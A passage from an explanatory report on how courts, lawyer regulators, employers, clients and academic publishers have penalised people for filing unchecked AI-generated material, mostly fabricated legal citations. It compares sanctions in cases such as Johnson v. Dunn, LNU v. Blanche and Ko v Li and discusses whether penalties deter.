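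Article 4.7 applies only if the arbitrators have given a direction on AI and a party has broken it. The guideline encourages them to record such decisions in a procedural order and offers a template. Arbitrators may require parties to disclose AI use that could affect the evidence or the outcome, but may not regulate private use that does not interfere with the proceedings. Even without a direction, a party is responsible for any fabricated citation it files, because under the guideline using AI does not reduce anyone's accountability. The guideline isn't binding and gives way to the applicable law and the arbitral institution's rules.

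The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals adopt or use as a guide, give these powers a firmer basis. Under article 9 of the 2020 version, arbitrators may infer that a document is unfavourable if a party fails, without a satisfactory explanation, to produce it when ordered. They may also consider bad faith over evidence when they allocate costs. A tribunal could therefore order a party to produce an expert's prompts and infer that they were unfavourable if it refused. Article 9 is less useful against fabricated citations, because the inference applies only to documents a party fails to produce.

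Arbitrators also have reason to be cautious, because a court can set aside an award if a party had no fair chance to present its case. Most awards are confidential, so it is hard to know whether any tribunal has drawn an inference over AI use.

### Dismissal and default

A few American judges have ended cases over fabricated citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan entered a default judgment against a company accused of selling stolen goods. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had kept filing fabricated citations, even in documents meant to explain the earlier ones. In October 2026 the court also ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000.

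In June 2026, the Iowa Court of Appeals dismissed a challenge to a child-support order, citing the "depth and breadth" of the apparent AI errors and the filer's inadequate answer when the court asked about them (Mealey's, 2026, *Possible AI Errors In Filings Lead To Dismissal Of Appeal In Iowa*). As in *Couvrette*, the response to being caught mattered as well as the original error. A single fake case seldom ends a lawsuit. Charlotin lists one Tel Aviv claim that the court dismissed after the lawyer cited a fake case, though the claim may have failed for other reasons.

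Ending a case is the heaviest penalty for the client, but its effect on the lawyer depends on how the lawyer gets paid. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings loses the whole fee, but one who bills by the hour may already have been paid. Judges also use the penalty so rarely that a lawyer deciding whether to check a brief can reasonably give it little weight.

### The innocent client

The main objection to these responses is that the client suffers for the lawyer's fault. Most clients don't know how their lawyer did the research and couldn't check it if they did. The US Supreme Court gave the traditional answer in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), when it upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit after the plaintiff's lawyer missed a conference with the judge. The Court reasoned that the client had chosen the lawyer and could not escape the consequences of the acts of a "freely selected agent".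 It added that the client could sue the lawyer for malpractice. This reasoning works for a company that hires and supervises its lawyers, but poorly for someone like the defendant in *Farris*, whose lawyer the court had appointed.

The objection is weaker when the client shares the blame, as one of the plaintiffs in *Couvrette* probably did. Self-represented litigants also bear the consequences of their own filings, but for a first mistake a warning makes more sense than dismissal.

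A judge can instead penalise the lawyer alone. Mooty paused all deadlines in *Miller* for 60 days so that the client could find a new lawyer. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Removing a lawyer still delays the client, and probably costs the client money, because the new lawyer has to learn the case.

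Requiring a lawyer to tell the client is less burdensome than penalizing the case. Rodriguez includes it among the sanctions that federal judges have used. In January 2026, a Georgia appeals court made a lawyer give the client a copy of its opinion, and a California federal judge made another lawyer inform the client of the errors. Mooty went further and ordered Harp to send the ruling to his clients in every pending case. Notice lets clients decide whether to keep the lawyer, and having to notify them may worry a lawyer more than a modest fine.

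Leave to refile protects the client's claim by allowing a new lawsuit after a dismissal or a new brief to replace a struck one. It does little good if the time limit for suing has passed, and it makes the opponent, who is usually innocent too, answer the same case twice. In *Williams v. Honl*, the court dealt with both problems by combining a new brief with a cost award. If the lawyer pays such an award personally, the client keeps the argument and the person who could have checked the citations bears the cost.

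## How do regulators, clients and publishers discipline careless AI use?

A judge's penalty normally covers one lawsuit, but a regulator can suspend or revoke the licence a lawyer needs for every case. A referral to the regulator therefore threatens a much larger loss than a fine of a few thousand dollars. That loss is slower and less certain, because the regulator has to investigate, bring charges and prove them. Consultants and scientists answer mainly to clients and publishers, who can act without any of these steps.

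### From a judge's order to a decision

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes the case of Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. In spring 2025 she filed a brief for a security company that was suing the city. About two weeks later, the city told the federal court that four of the cases she cited did not exist. The judge gave her until September to produce them. Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases, some with similar names, before admitting that she had used AI. In October the judge fined her $7,500 and ordered her to send copies of the order to her client, the Cleveland bar association and the state court where the lawsuit had begun.

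The bar association acts as the prosecutor. In 2025 it filed a complaint against Wilson with the state's Board of Professional Conduct, which held a hearing in March 2026 and recommended a suspension. The Supreme Court of Ohio, which makes the final decision, suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026, about 13 months after the fine and a year and a half after the brief.

Her suspension is weak evidence of how a lawyer would be punished for citing four fake cases alone, because the complaint covered five client matters. In one of them, she neglected a couple's dispute with a roofing company, and they won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By the disciplinary hearing, she had paid none of the court-ordered sums, including the $250 a month she had agreed to pay towards the fine.

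Lawyers can shorten the disciplinary process by admitting the charges and agreeing on a penalty with the regulator, which a judge or tribunal then approves. The earliest well-known case, recorded in *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023) by Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge, ended this way. In May 2023 Crabill filed a motion citing cases he had found through ChatGPT and not read. He discovered before the hearing that they were wrong or fictitious but said nothing, and when the judge raised doubts he blamed an intern. He admitted the truth six days later. In November he agreed to a suspension of a year and a day. He had to serve 90 days and would avoid the rest if he completed two years of probation.

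Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* describes a milder penalty, which California's bar announced in April 2026. Sepideh Ardestani had filed one motion in a wage dispute with citations that were non-existent, misquoted or misrepresented, and had blamed human error. A federal judge had already fined her $1,500. The bar's court suspended her for a year but required her to serve only 30 days, and it also ordered probation, courses and a further $1,000 payment. It held that she had not been forthcoming with the judge, and weighed that against her 14 years without discipline and her care for her sick father. Her case is probably a better guide than Wilson's to what an established lawyer risks with one bad filing.

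The same bar charged two other lawyers that spring, one of them with three counts of moral turpitude, a charge that covers dishonesty. Konnath (2026), *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*, reports that a Los Angeles lawyer accepted discipline in February for appeal briefs full of invented quotations. One of the bar's judges has also refused to move an AI citation case into its alternative discipline programme, which is meant for lawyers with addiction or mental health problems. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that she was unsure whether any AI citation case could qualify.

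### Suspension by a court

A court can suspend a lawyer from appearing before it without waiting for a regulator. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is the most detailed example. Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two immigration lawyers in California, worked at a firm where law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in briefs. Neither lawyer read the cases the graduates cited. The opening brief, which Sethi signed, cited two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and the government's lawyers did not point them out.

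Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that the two cases were typing errors and asked to replace them with real ones that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither real case supported the points in the brief. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded about a minute later that it was "possible". The judges later found five fabricated citations in two of Sethi's other cases.

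In June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said the sanctions were this severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. The lawyers argued that they had not suspected AI use because their firm prohibited it. The judges held that the policy was irrelevant, since whoever signs a brief must read the cases it cites, however it was drafted. The lawyers' clients, who were seeking asylum, still won their appeal.

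A suspension from one court may have little effect on a lawyer who works mostly elsewhere, but other bodies can copy it, a practice called reciprocal discipline. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) describes a case at the Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal in the US Justice Department. Federal regulations require the board to suspend any lawyer whom a federal court has suspended, unless the lawyer shows good cause for an exception. Government lawyers requested Sethi's suspension on 15 June, and on 1 July the board suspended him from practising before the immigration courts, the board itself and the Department of Homeland Security, which account for most of the work available to an immigration lawyer.

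Sethi asked the board to require him to verify his citations or disclose any AI use instead of suspending him. The board refused, given the Ninth Circuit's findings, and called his account of the hardship to his clients conclusory. It backdated the six-month suspension to 13 June so that the two suspensions ran concurrently.

In *Payne v. State*, Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, Georgia, used AI to draft briefs and did not check them. The briefs opposed a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder. Leslie also drafted the order that the trial judge issued against Payne. According to Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, nine citations in that order were fake or did not support the points they were cited for. Leslie later identified twelve more bad citations in her briefs to the trial court.

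The Supreme Court of Georgia raised the fake cases at a hearing on 18 March 2026 and ruled on 5 May. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, told the trial judge to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers, and admonished the whole district attorney's office. Two justices objected to the admonishment because the district attorney had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. Their objection has some force, since an office that expects the same public rebuke however it responds has less reason to respond well. But the majority was penalising the lack of checks before the filing, which a later apology does not change.

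Judges can also bar lawyers from a whole district. Steptoe, a law firm, describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in which both sides filed fabricated citations. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified every lawyer in the case, four in all. The two who came from other states also lost the right to appear in the district for two years.

### Canada, England and Australia

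In July 2026 Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended Jisuh Lee, the lawyer in *Ko v Li*, for six months and ordered her to pay the regulator C$10,000. Mach (2026), in *‘Out of character’*, reports that this may be the first Canadian suspension to rest partly on AI-generated citations. In spring 2025 Justice Frederick Myers could not find several of the cases she had cited. Lee told him that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, and he accepted her apology. A law society investigator then asked Lee, who had not employed an associate since 2020, to name the employee, and she eventually admitted that she had written the argument herself.

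The investigation therefore uncovered a lie that the judge had believed. A regulator is better placed to do this than a court with one afternoon for the matter. Lee and the law society jointly proposed the six months. The tribunal accepted the proposal in light of her remorse, a 30-year career without discipline, her inexperience with ChatGPT and the contempt proceedings she still faced. It also noted that she had kept representing her client for free after legal aid withdrew.

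England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided its first case on AI hallucinations in 2026. Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer (someone qualified abroad whom the English regulator supervises), already faced charges over a criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work. In March he answered the charges with a document containing misleading quotations and citations from an AI tool. The regulator's lawyers spotted them without a judge's referral and added a charge. Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that Kumar had also used AI to write the email explaining his first answer, and that the email contained further errors.

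The tribunal struck Kumar off, ending his registration as a lawyer. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports that it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI errors alone. Nobody had accused Kumar of dishonesty over the AI errors, so striking him off for those alone would be a very severe penalty for failing to check. But he had repeated the mistake while explaining it and also had a conviction, and the tribunal may be gentler with a lawyer whose only misconduct is citing fake cases.

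In *Cork v Smith*, an insolvency case, the large international law firm Pinsent Masons gave the court citations fabricated by AI, then used AI again to draft the letter explaining them, which was also inaccurate. The judge concluded that the firm had misled the court twice, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). The firm referred itself and three of its solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. English firms have to report their own serious breaches, so a self-referral is not entirely voluntary, but reporting promptly can still help the firm when the regulator decides what to do.

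In Australia, a regulator has acted against a lawyer who seems to have been careless but honest. In July 2024 a Melbourne solicitor gave a family court judge a list of cases that his legal software had produced with AI, and the judge could not find them. The solicitor admitted that he had not checked the list, apologised, and paid the other side's costs of the wasted hearing. In the ruling, known as *Dayal*, the judge still referred him to the Victorian Legal Services Board because lawyers were increasingly using such tools. A year later, in August 2025, the board changed the terms of his practising certificate. He can no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and for two years he may work only as an employee under supervision.

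| Lawyer | Who decided | Time from discovery to decision | Penalty | Dishonesty or other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabill (Colorado) | Disciplinary judge | About six months | 90 days' suspension, then probation | Blamed an intern |
| Dayal (Victoria) | Regulator | About a year | Two years of supervised practice | None known |
| Sethi and Rounds (Ninth Circuit) | Court | At least seven months | Six months' suspension from that court, $2,500 each | False statements to the court |
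| Lee (Ontario) | Tribunal | Over a year | Six months' suspension, C$10,000 | Lied to the judge and the regulator |
| Leslie (Georgia) | Court | Seven weeks | Six months' suspension from that court | Wrong answer to the court about her draft order |
| Kumar (England) | Tribunal | About six months | Struck off | Criminal conviction |
| Wilson (Ohio) | State supreme court | About a year and a half | Indefinite suspension | Neglect of other clients, false statements |

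Courts that suspend lawyers directly can act in weeks, while regulators usually take six to eighteen months. Meanwhile, a lawyer can keep filing unchecked documents in other courts, whose judges may not know about the investigation.

### How often a referral ends in a penalty

In mid-January 2026 the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, counted 312 cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and 70 cases that a court had referred to a regulator. If all 70 involved lawyers, courts referred about 22% of the cases involving lawyers.

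No regulator appears to publish the share of these referrals that ends in a penalty. The cases in the table cannot be used to estimate it, because regulators publicise their successes and rarely announce that they have closed a file. Most referrals are also recent. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 59 in 2025, and since a case takes a year or more, many of those are probably still open. The State Bar of Arizona's *Warning* mentions only that "several cases" have reached the bar.

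Deterrence depends heavily on the missing figure. Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 a year and cannot work while suspended, so a six-month suspension costs $100,000. In the earlier example, checking was worth the cost once the loss exceeded about $9,150. With a 22% chance of referral, the threat of a six-month suspension is enough on its own if about 40% of referrals end in one. A 30-day suspension like Ardestani's costs this lawyer about $16,000, which would not be enough even if every referral led to one. Most lawyers don't know these odds any better than the researchers do, and some will greatly overestimate them.

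### Training, supervision and publicity

Regulators and courts often add measures meant to change how a lawyer works, most commonly compulsory training. Georgia's Supreme Court told Leslie to complete 12 extra hours on ethics, brief writing and AI before she could apply to return. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* reports that courses on AI are multiplying. It quotes a federal judge in Texas, who teaches such courses, saying that lawyers want more guidance and "we haven't been giving them enough".

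Training makes sense for someone like Lee, who told her regulator that she did not know about hallucinations until the judge confronted her. It helps less when a lawyer knew the risk and was short of time. Leslie's ignorance is harder to believe, since *Mata* was more than two years old when she filed her last brief in December 2025.

Under supervised practice, a second person reads the lawyer's work, which raises the chance that someone notices an error before the document reaches a court. A supervisor who reads the sources can catch misrepresented authority as well as fake cases. In the Victorian case, both the solicitor and his supervisor must report to the board every three months. Supervision is expensive, and a lawyer with a sole practice may have to close it.

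As part of the penalty, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Lnu* required Sethi and Rounds to send a copy within ten days to their clients, to the opposing lawyers and the judge in every pending case, and to every lawyer in their firm. This burden grows with the size of the practice, which makes it appropriate for a firm that files many briefs written by unlicensed graduates. Unlike a fine, it probably also makes errors in future filings more likely to be caught, since an opponent who has just received such an order is likely to look up every case the firm cites.

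For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used generative AI on a filing, name the tool, and certify that the signer has reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority. A lawyer who signs without checking would risk a criminal charge. But the certificate covers only whether the sources exist, so it does little to stop lawyers from misrepresenting what those sources say, which the court thought might prove more dangerous than fabrication in the long run.

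Some judges use sanctions to teach other lawyers. In January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia ordered one lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). A second lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a charity that provides legal services. The policy may be more useful to the group's members than news of another fine, because they can follow it.

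Some evidence suggests that penalties change how offenders work, but most of it comes from the offenders themselves. Sethi and Rounds told the Ninth Circuit that they had hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief, and Clayton County's district attorney promised to extend her office's internet policy to AI. They were all awaiting a decision at the time, so they had reason to show that they were improving. After promising to fix the other affected cases, Sethi filed a correction in one of them that called two fabricated citations "errors" without telling the court that they had never existed.

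### Employers and clients

An employer can act faster than a regulator and needs less proof. Leslie's office suspended her, put her on a performance plan and filed a grievance with the state bar before Georgia's Supreme Court had ruled, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department's ethics office has referred two of the department's lawyers to an internal misconduct unit, which can recommend that state bars discipline them. The problems included giving confidential documents to a public AI service and misleading a judge about how AI errors had got into a filing. The department did not name the lawyers, which spares them public embarrassment, though colleagues may well know who they are.

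Employers also decide whether checking is part of the job. The State Bar of California says managing lawyers must set reasonable policies, training and oversight for AI. *Lnu* suggests that a policy is not enough. The firm banned AI and required its brief writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer confirmed that they did.

The best-known penalty outside law came from a client. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The contract was for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published Deloitte's report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.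 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool, and the department said the recommendations still stood.

A refund, like the Sixth Circuit's refusal to pay the lawyer in *Farris*, costs the business money for the work it did badly. But a refund depends on the client discovering the errors. Rudge could check the Deloitte report because the department had published it, and he knew the academic field well enough to be suspicious. Most consulting reports go only to the client, which hired the consultants partly because it lacked that knowledge. Deloitte's refund was also tiny for a firm of its size, so the worldwide press coverage was surely the heavier penalty.

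Refunds and lawsuits are common enough after AI failures that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) added categories for such responses to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. The study drew on 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model to classify the reported responses. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries included at least one response in the new categories, which also cover restrictions, enforcement action and denials. The data record what the media reported, so they cannot show whether an organisation kept its promises or repeated its mistake.

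Public penalties for failing to check AI output are much harder to find against accountants or doctors than against lawyers. Accountants and doctors may make fewer such errors, but it is at least as likely that their errors are detected less often. Opponents scrutinise court filings, while auditors' working papers and patients' notes are confidential. If an AI error harms a patient, any complaint will probably be about the treatment, and the regulator can deal with it as ordinary poor practice without mentioning AI. Regulators don't need new rules for this. Britain's General Medical Council and its Australian counterpart both tell doctors that they remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI.

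In accounting, the AI penalty that attracted the most attention was for cheating. KPMG's Australian firm fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to answer an internal test on AI use. The case became public in February 2026.

### Scientific publishing

Scientists have no licensing body, so when they cite invented papers, any penalty usually comes from the publisher. Researchers in computer science and physics post papers on the server arXiv before peer review. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained in May 2026 that arXiv bans authors for a year if their submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what a language model wrote. His examples included invented references and a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text. After the ban, arXiv takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. He reasoned that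 readers cannot trust anything else in such a paper, much as the judge in *Kohls* did when she excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration.

Unlike a graduated sanction, this one imposes the full penalty for a first offence. A section chair has to confirm the moderator's finding, and authors can appeal. The rule applies to every author, so each has a reason to check the references, though in a paper with ten authors each may assume that another has done it. Requiring incontrovertible evidence keeps the rule fair, but, as with court decisions, it leaves out most misrepresented sources, because they could be honest misreadings.

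Large machine-learning conferences can reject papers, which matters a lot to researchers whose careers depend on acceptance. In November 2025 the organisers of ICLR, one of the three biggest, said that they treat invented references as a breach of their ethics code and reject papers containing them without further review. The researchers then lose several months waiting for another conference's deadline.

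Papers fare better when their invented references are found only after acceptance. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers that another leading conference, NeurIPS, had accepted for 2025. GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. The organisers replied that incorrect references in about 1% of papers did not necessarily invalidate the research. That is true of most papers, but lawyers who cite a fake case for a sound point of law make the same argument. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Lnu*, holding that it was the lawyer's job to find the real case.

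## Do penalties rise with the seriousness of the misconduct?

Graduated sanctions require heavier penalties for worse conduct. Courts mostly agree that lying about a fabricated citation makes the misconduct more serious. They agree much less about what penalty an honest but careless lawyer deserves, and similar mistakes can lead to anything from a reminder to removal from the case.

### The English list of powers

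In June 2025, after the wasted costs order in the *Ayinde* housing case, two senior judges considered the lawyers' conduct again, along with a second case. Sharp (2025), in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, listed what a court can do when lawyers fail in their duties to it.

| Power | When it fits false citations |
|---|---|
| Public admonishment | Rarely enough on its own |
| Cost order or wasted costs order | The lawyer's conduct wasted another party's money |
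| Striking out the case | No general test, but an earlier judge did it to an appeal with 25 fake cases |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be right whenever a lawyer cites a fake case |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true (up to two years in prison) |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to interfere with justice (up to life in prison) |

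Sharp also named seven factors that should guide the choice: the need to enforce standards, how the false material got into the filing, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, any steps to limit the damage, the time and money others spent, the effect on the lawsuit, and proportionate cost. She did not weight them or match them to particular powers, so two judges could apply them to the same facts and choose different penalties.

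This scale rarely starts with a mild penalty. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, most offenders get persuasion first. Sharp, however, thought fake material so dangerous to the justice system that admonishment alone would not be enough, "save in exceptional circumstances". An English lawyer can therefore expect a referral even for a first offence.

The panel found that Sarah Forey, Ayinde's barrister, might have committed contempt, because she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then denied it in a signed witness statement. It still decided against contempt proceedings. Some of the facts were too hard to settle in such proceedings, which also could not deal with the people who had trained and supervised her. She had already faced public criticism and a referral. She was also very junior and seemed to be working beyond her competence in difficult circumstances. The panel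 mainly wanted lawyers to understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and it warned that its leniency was "not a precedent".

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing two Qatari financial companies for £89.4 million. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on legal research that the client had done partly with AI. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the same judge it was cited to. The panel accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were fake, so contempt did not arise.

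Forey may have lied, Hussain had been careless, and the solicitor who ran Ayinde's law centre had responded badly to a warning. The panel referred all three to their regulators and left the regulators to distinguish between them.

### Owning up

US evidence suggests that penalties also depend on how lawyers respond once their misconduct is discovered. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. A stricter sample kept only cases with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about the lawyer's response. Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. But serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors after a warning, and markedly less common when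 they admitted the problem promptly.

This pattern doesn't prove that admitting an error causes a milder penalty. Small errors may be easier to admit, and a judge who has decided on a heavy penalty has reason to dwell on the lawyer's evasions in the order. But lawyers who correct a filing before anyone complains will often not appear in the database, so the benefit of acting early could be larger than the cases suggest.

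One appeals court has explicitly linked a lawyer's penalty to her failure to accept responsibility. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) concerned a brief in which Heather Hersh defended a colleague at her firm against an earlier sanction. The brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh first told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. When the court asked directly, she said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that they would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility.

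Hersh's record looks like a small example of escalation. Eight months earlier, another federal judge in Texas had found that she acted recklessly in a different case. He imposed no fine but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to one.

The fine was still a weak reason to tell the truth. Suppose admitting the error costs $1,000, a failed cover story costs $2,500, and a cover story fools the judge half the time. Lying then costs $1,250 on average, only $250 more than honesty. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, by contrast, the lawyer received a six-month suspension for the cover-up, a penalty that makes lying a bad choice even for someone confident of success.

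### Johnson v. Dunn

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the Northern District of Alabama took a much harsher approach to lawyers who had owned up. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, had filed two routine motions with five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had added the citations from ChatGPT without checking them. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, allowed his name on the motions and assumed that someone else had checked. All three apologised.

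Judge Manasco wrote that "reprimands and modest fines" had become common in such cases and were "insufficient deterrents". She wanted a sanction strong enough to make unchecked AI use "unprofitable". She added that embarrassment has little effect when the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer, as the Alabama agency had done. That weakens the case for relying on publicity to back up a modest fine.

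The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give her order to their clients, colleagues, opposing lawyers and judges in other active cases. She decided against suspending them because of an independent investigation that their firm, Butler Snow, had commissioned. She did not penalize the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required them to check the results.

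The lawyers' firm argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, because doing so would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip the check. This reasoning is sound, because the existence of a supporting case doesn't show whether the lawyer checked.

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think the Alabama judge went too far. They point out that two of the three lawyers did not know about the ChatGPT search, that the motions stated the law correctly, and that the opponent lost little beyond the work of exposing the errors. Five days before the Alabama order, a bankruptcy court in Illinois had fined a lawyer $5,500 and ordered training for similar conduct in *In re Martin*. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the special master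 penalised the firms but did not name the individual lawyers. Artigliere and Hamilton fear that heavier sanctions will confuse lawyers and discourage them from using valuable tools.

The comparison with *Martin* is hard to rebut, and *Miller*, a later case from the same Alabama court, adds to the problem. The judge in *Miller* thought a public reprimand was enough for the invented quotations themselves. The argument about the two lawyers who didn't know about ChatGPT is weaker. The junior lawyer trusted the partner, the partner trusted ChatGPT, and the group leader trusted them both. Penalising only the person who used AI would leave everyone else who signs a document with little reason to check it.

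### Similar errors, different results

In July 2026, three American courts reached different results within three days, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. A bankruptcy judge in Texas ordered a lawyer and his clients to pay nearly $30,000 in fees, and the lawyer to take six hours of training. A federal judge in Michigan imposed no sanction on government lawyers who had cited a case that did not exist. In the third case, the majority at the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, did not name the lawyer responsible.

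*In re Bernardo Romero* (Scudder, 2026) was a dispute over the interest on a homeowner's unpaid property taxes. Scudder responded to errors in the creditor's brief with a "general reminder" to take care. The homeowner had conceded that the errors did not materially affect the appeal. Judge Hamilton dissented. He described "an astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations, named the lawyer, and said that sanctions would be appropriate because the errors had made the court's work harder.

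Credit Slips' *A Light Tap on the Wrist for AI Use Misuse?* (2026), a post on a bankruptcy law blog, asks what the light penalty teaches students and lawyers about relying too heavily on AI. It probably also teaches opposing lawyers that finding AI errors can go unrewarded, since the homeowner's lawyer found the errors, was candid about their limited effect, and received nothing for the work.

Hamilton cited three recent sanctions by the same court, but these varied as well. In March the court only admonished a former chief immigration judge for two fake cases and a false quotation, and found her denial of AI use plausible (Bott (2026), *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*). In June it fined another lawyer $5,000 for two briefs full of false material generated by ChatGPT (Sawicki (2026), *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*). Between those two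 decisions, a federal judge in Indiana relied on the appeals court's guidance to impose a $2,000 sanction instead of the $7,500 that a magistrate judge had recommended (Konnath (2026), *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*). Appellate guidance can therefore change what trial judges do, though here it lowered the penalty.

| Case | What the lawyers filed | How they responded | Outcome |
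|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025) | Five false citations in two motions | Admitted it and apologised | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral |
| *In re Martin* (July 2025) | Fake authorities and quotations | Accepted responsibility and withdrew the brief | $5,500 and training |
| *Fletcher* (February 2026) | 16 fabricated quotations, five other misstatements | Evaded the court's questions | $2,500 |
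| *In re Rosslyn2016*, Texas (July 2026) | Errors that took the judge seven pages to list | Blamed an old template | $29,877 in fees and training |
| *Romero* (July 2026) | "An astonishing number" of errors | Answered when the court ordered it | General reminder |

Some of the variation is legitimate, because the Texas award repaid the other side for 44.6 hours of work, whereas the fine in *Fletcher* went to the court. But judges also disagree about how serious the basic mistake is. One federal judge in Texas, whom Artigliere and Hamilton quote, thinks many colleagues have overreacted and compares missing an AI error to missing a first-year lawyer's mistake.

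Self-represented litigants usually get only a warning. internetcases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* describes an Oregon bankruptcy judge who warned such a litigant in 2025 but saw no need for a sanction, because the case was failing anyway. This leniency fits a graduated scale, but not every self-represented litigant receives it. The man whose appeal an English judge struck out over 25 fake cases was representing himself, but the judge counted his past as a solicitor against him. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a self-represented litigant had to pay the costs that fabricated citations caused, and the litigant in *Boersma* lost her appeal.

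### When a sanction follows the lawyer

A modest first penalty can have larger consequences later. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming judge fined T. Michael Morgan, of the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, and another lawyer $1,000 each for signing motions they had not read, but let Morgan stay in the case. In May 2026 Morgan asked to appear in a lawsuit in Massachusetts, where he had no licence and needed the court's permission. He disclosed the fine, as required, and the Massachusetts judge refused his request.

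Salinger (2026) gave several reasons besides the fine for refusing Morgan's request in *Glenn Wilder and Others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*. Morgan had not shown that he had changed his practice, and he had broken local rules by filing the request himself and failing to certify the correct fee. Morgan asked Salinger to withdraw the ruling, saying that he would have to report it elsewhere and that it could start a "domino effect" of refusals across the country. Salinger declined in June. The clients already had five other lawyers and did not claim that losing Morgan would harm them.

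The refusal partly answers the objection that a new judge will treat a second offence as a first. Lawyers who seek temporary admission in other states often have to disclose past sanctions, so a $1,000 fine can be the smallest part of the loss for someone with a national practice. Calvert (2026) makes the same point in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, that an AI failure in one place can harm a lawyer in another. But the disclosure requirement doesn't affect lawyers who practise only in their home state.

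Morgan also said he had not expected a refusal, because nobody opposed his request and the Wyoming judge had let him stay. A consequence that lawyers do not foresee cannot make them check beforehand. Now that the decision is public, it can deter other lawyers who hear of it.

### Why unpredictability matters

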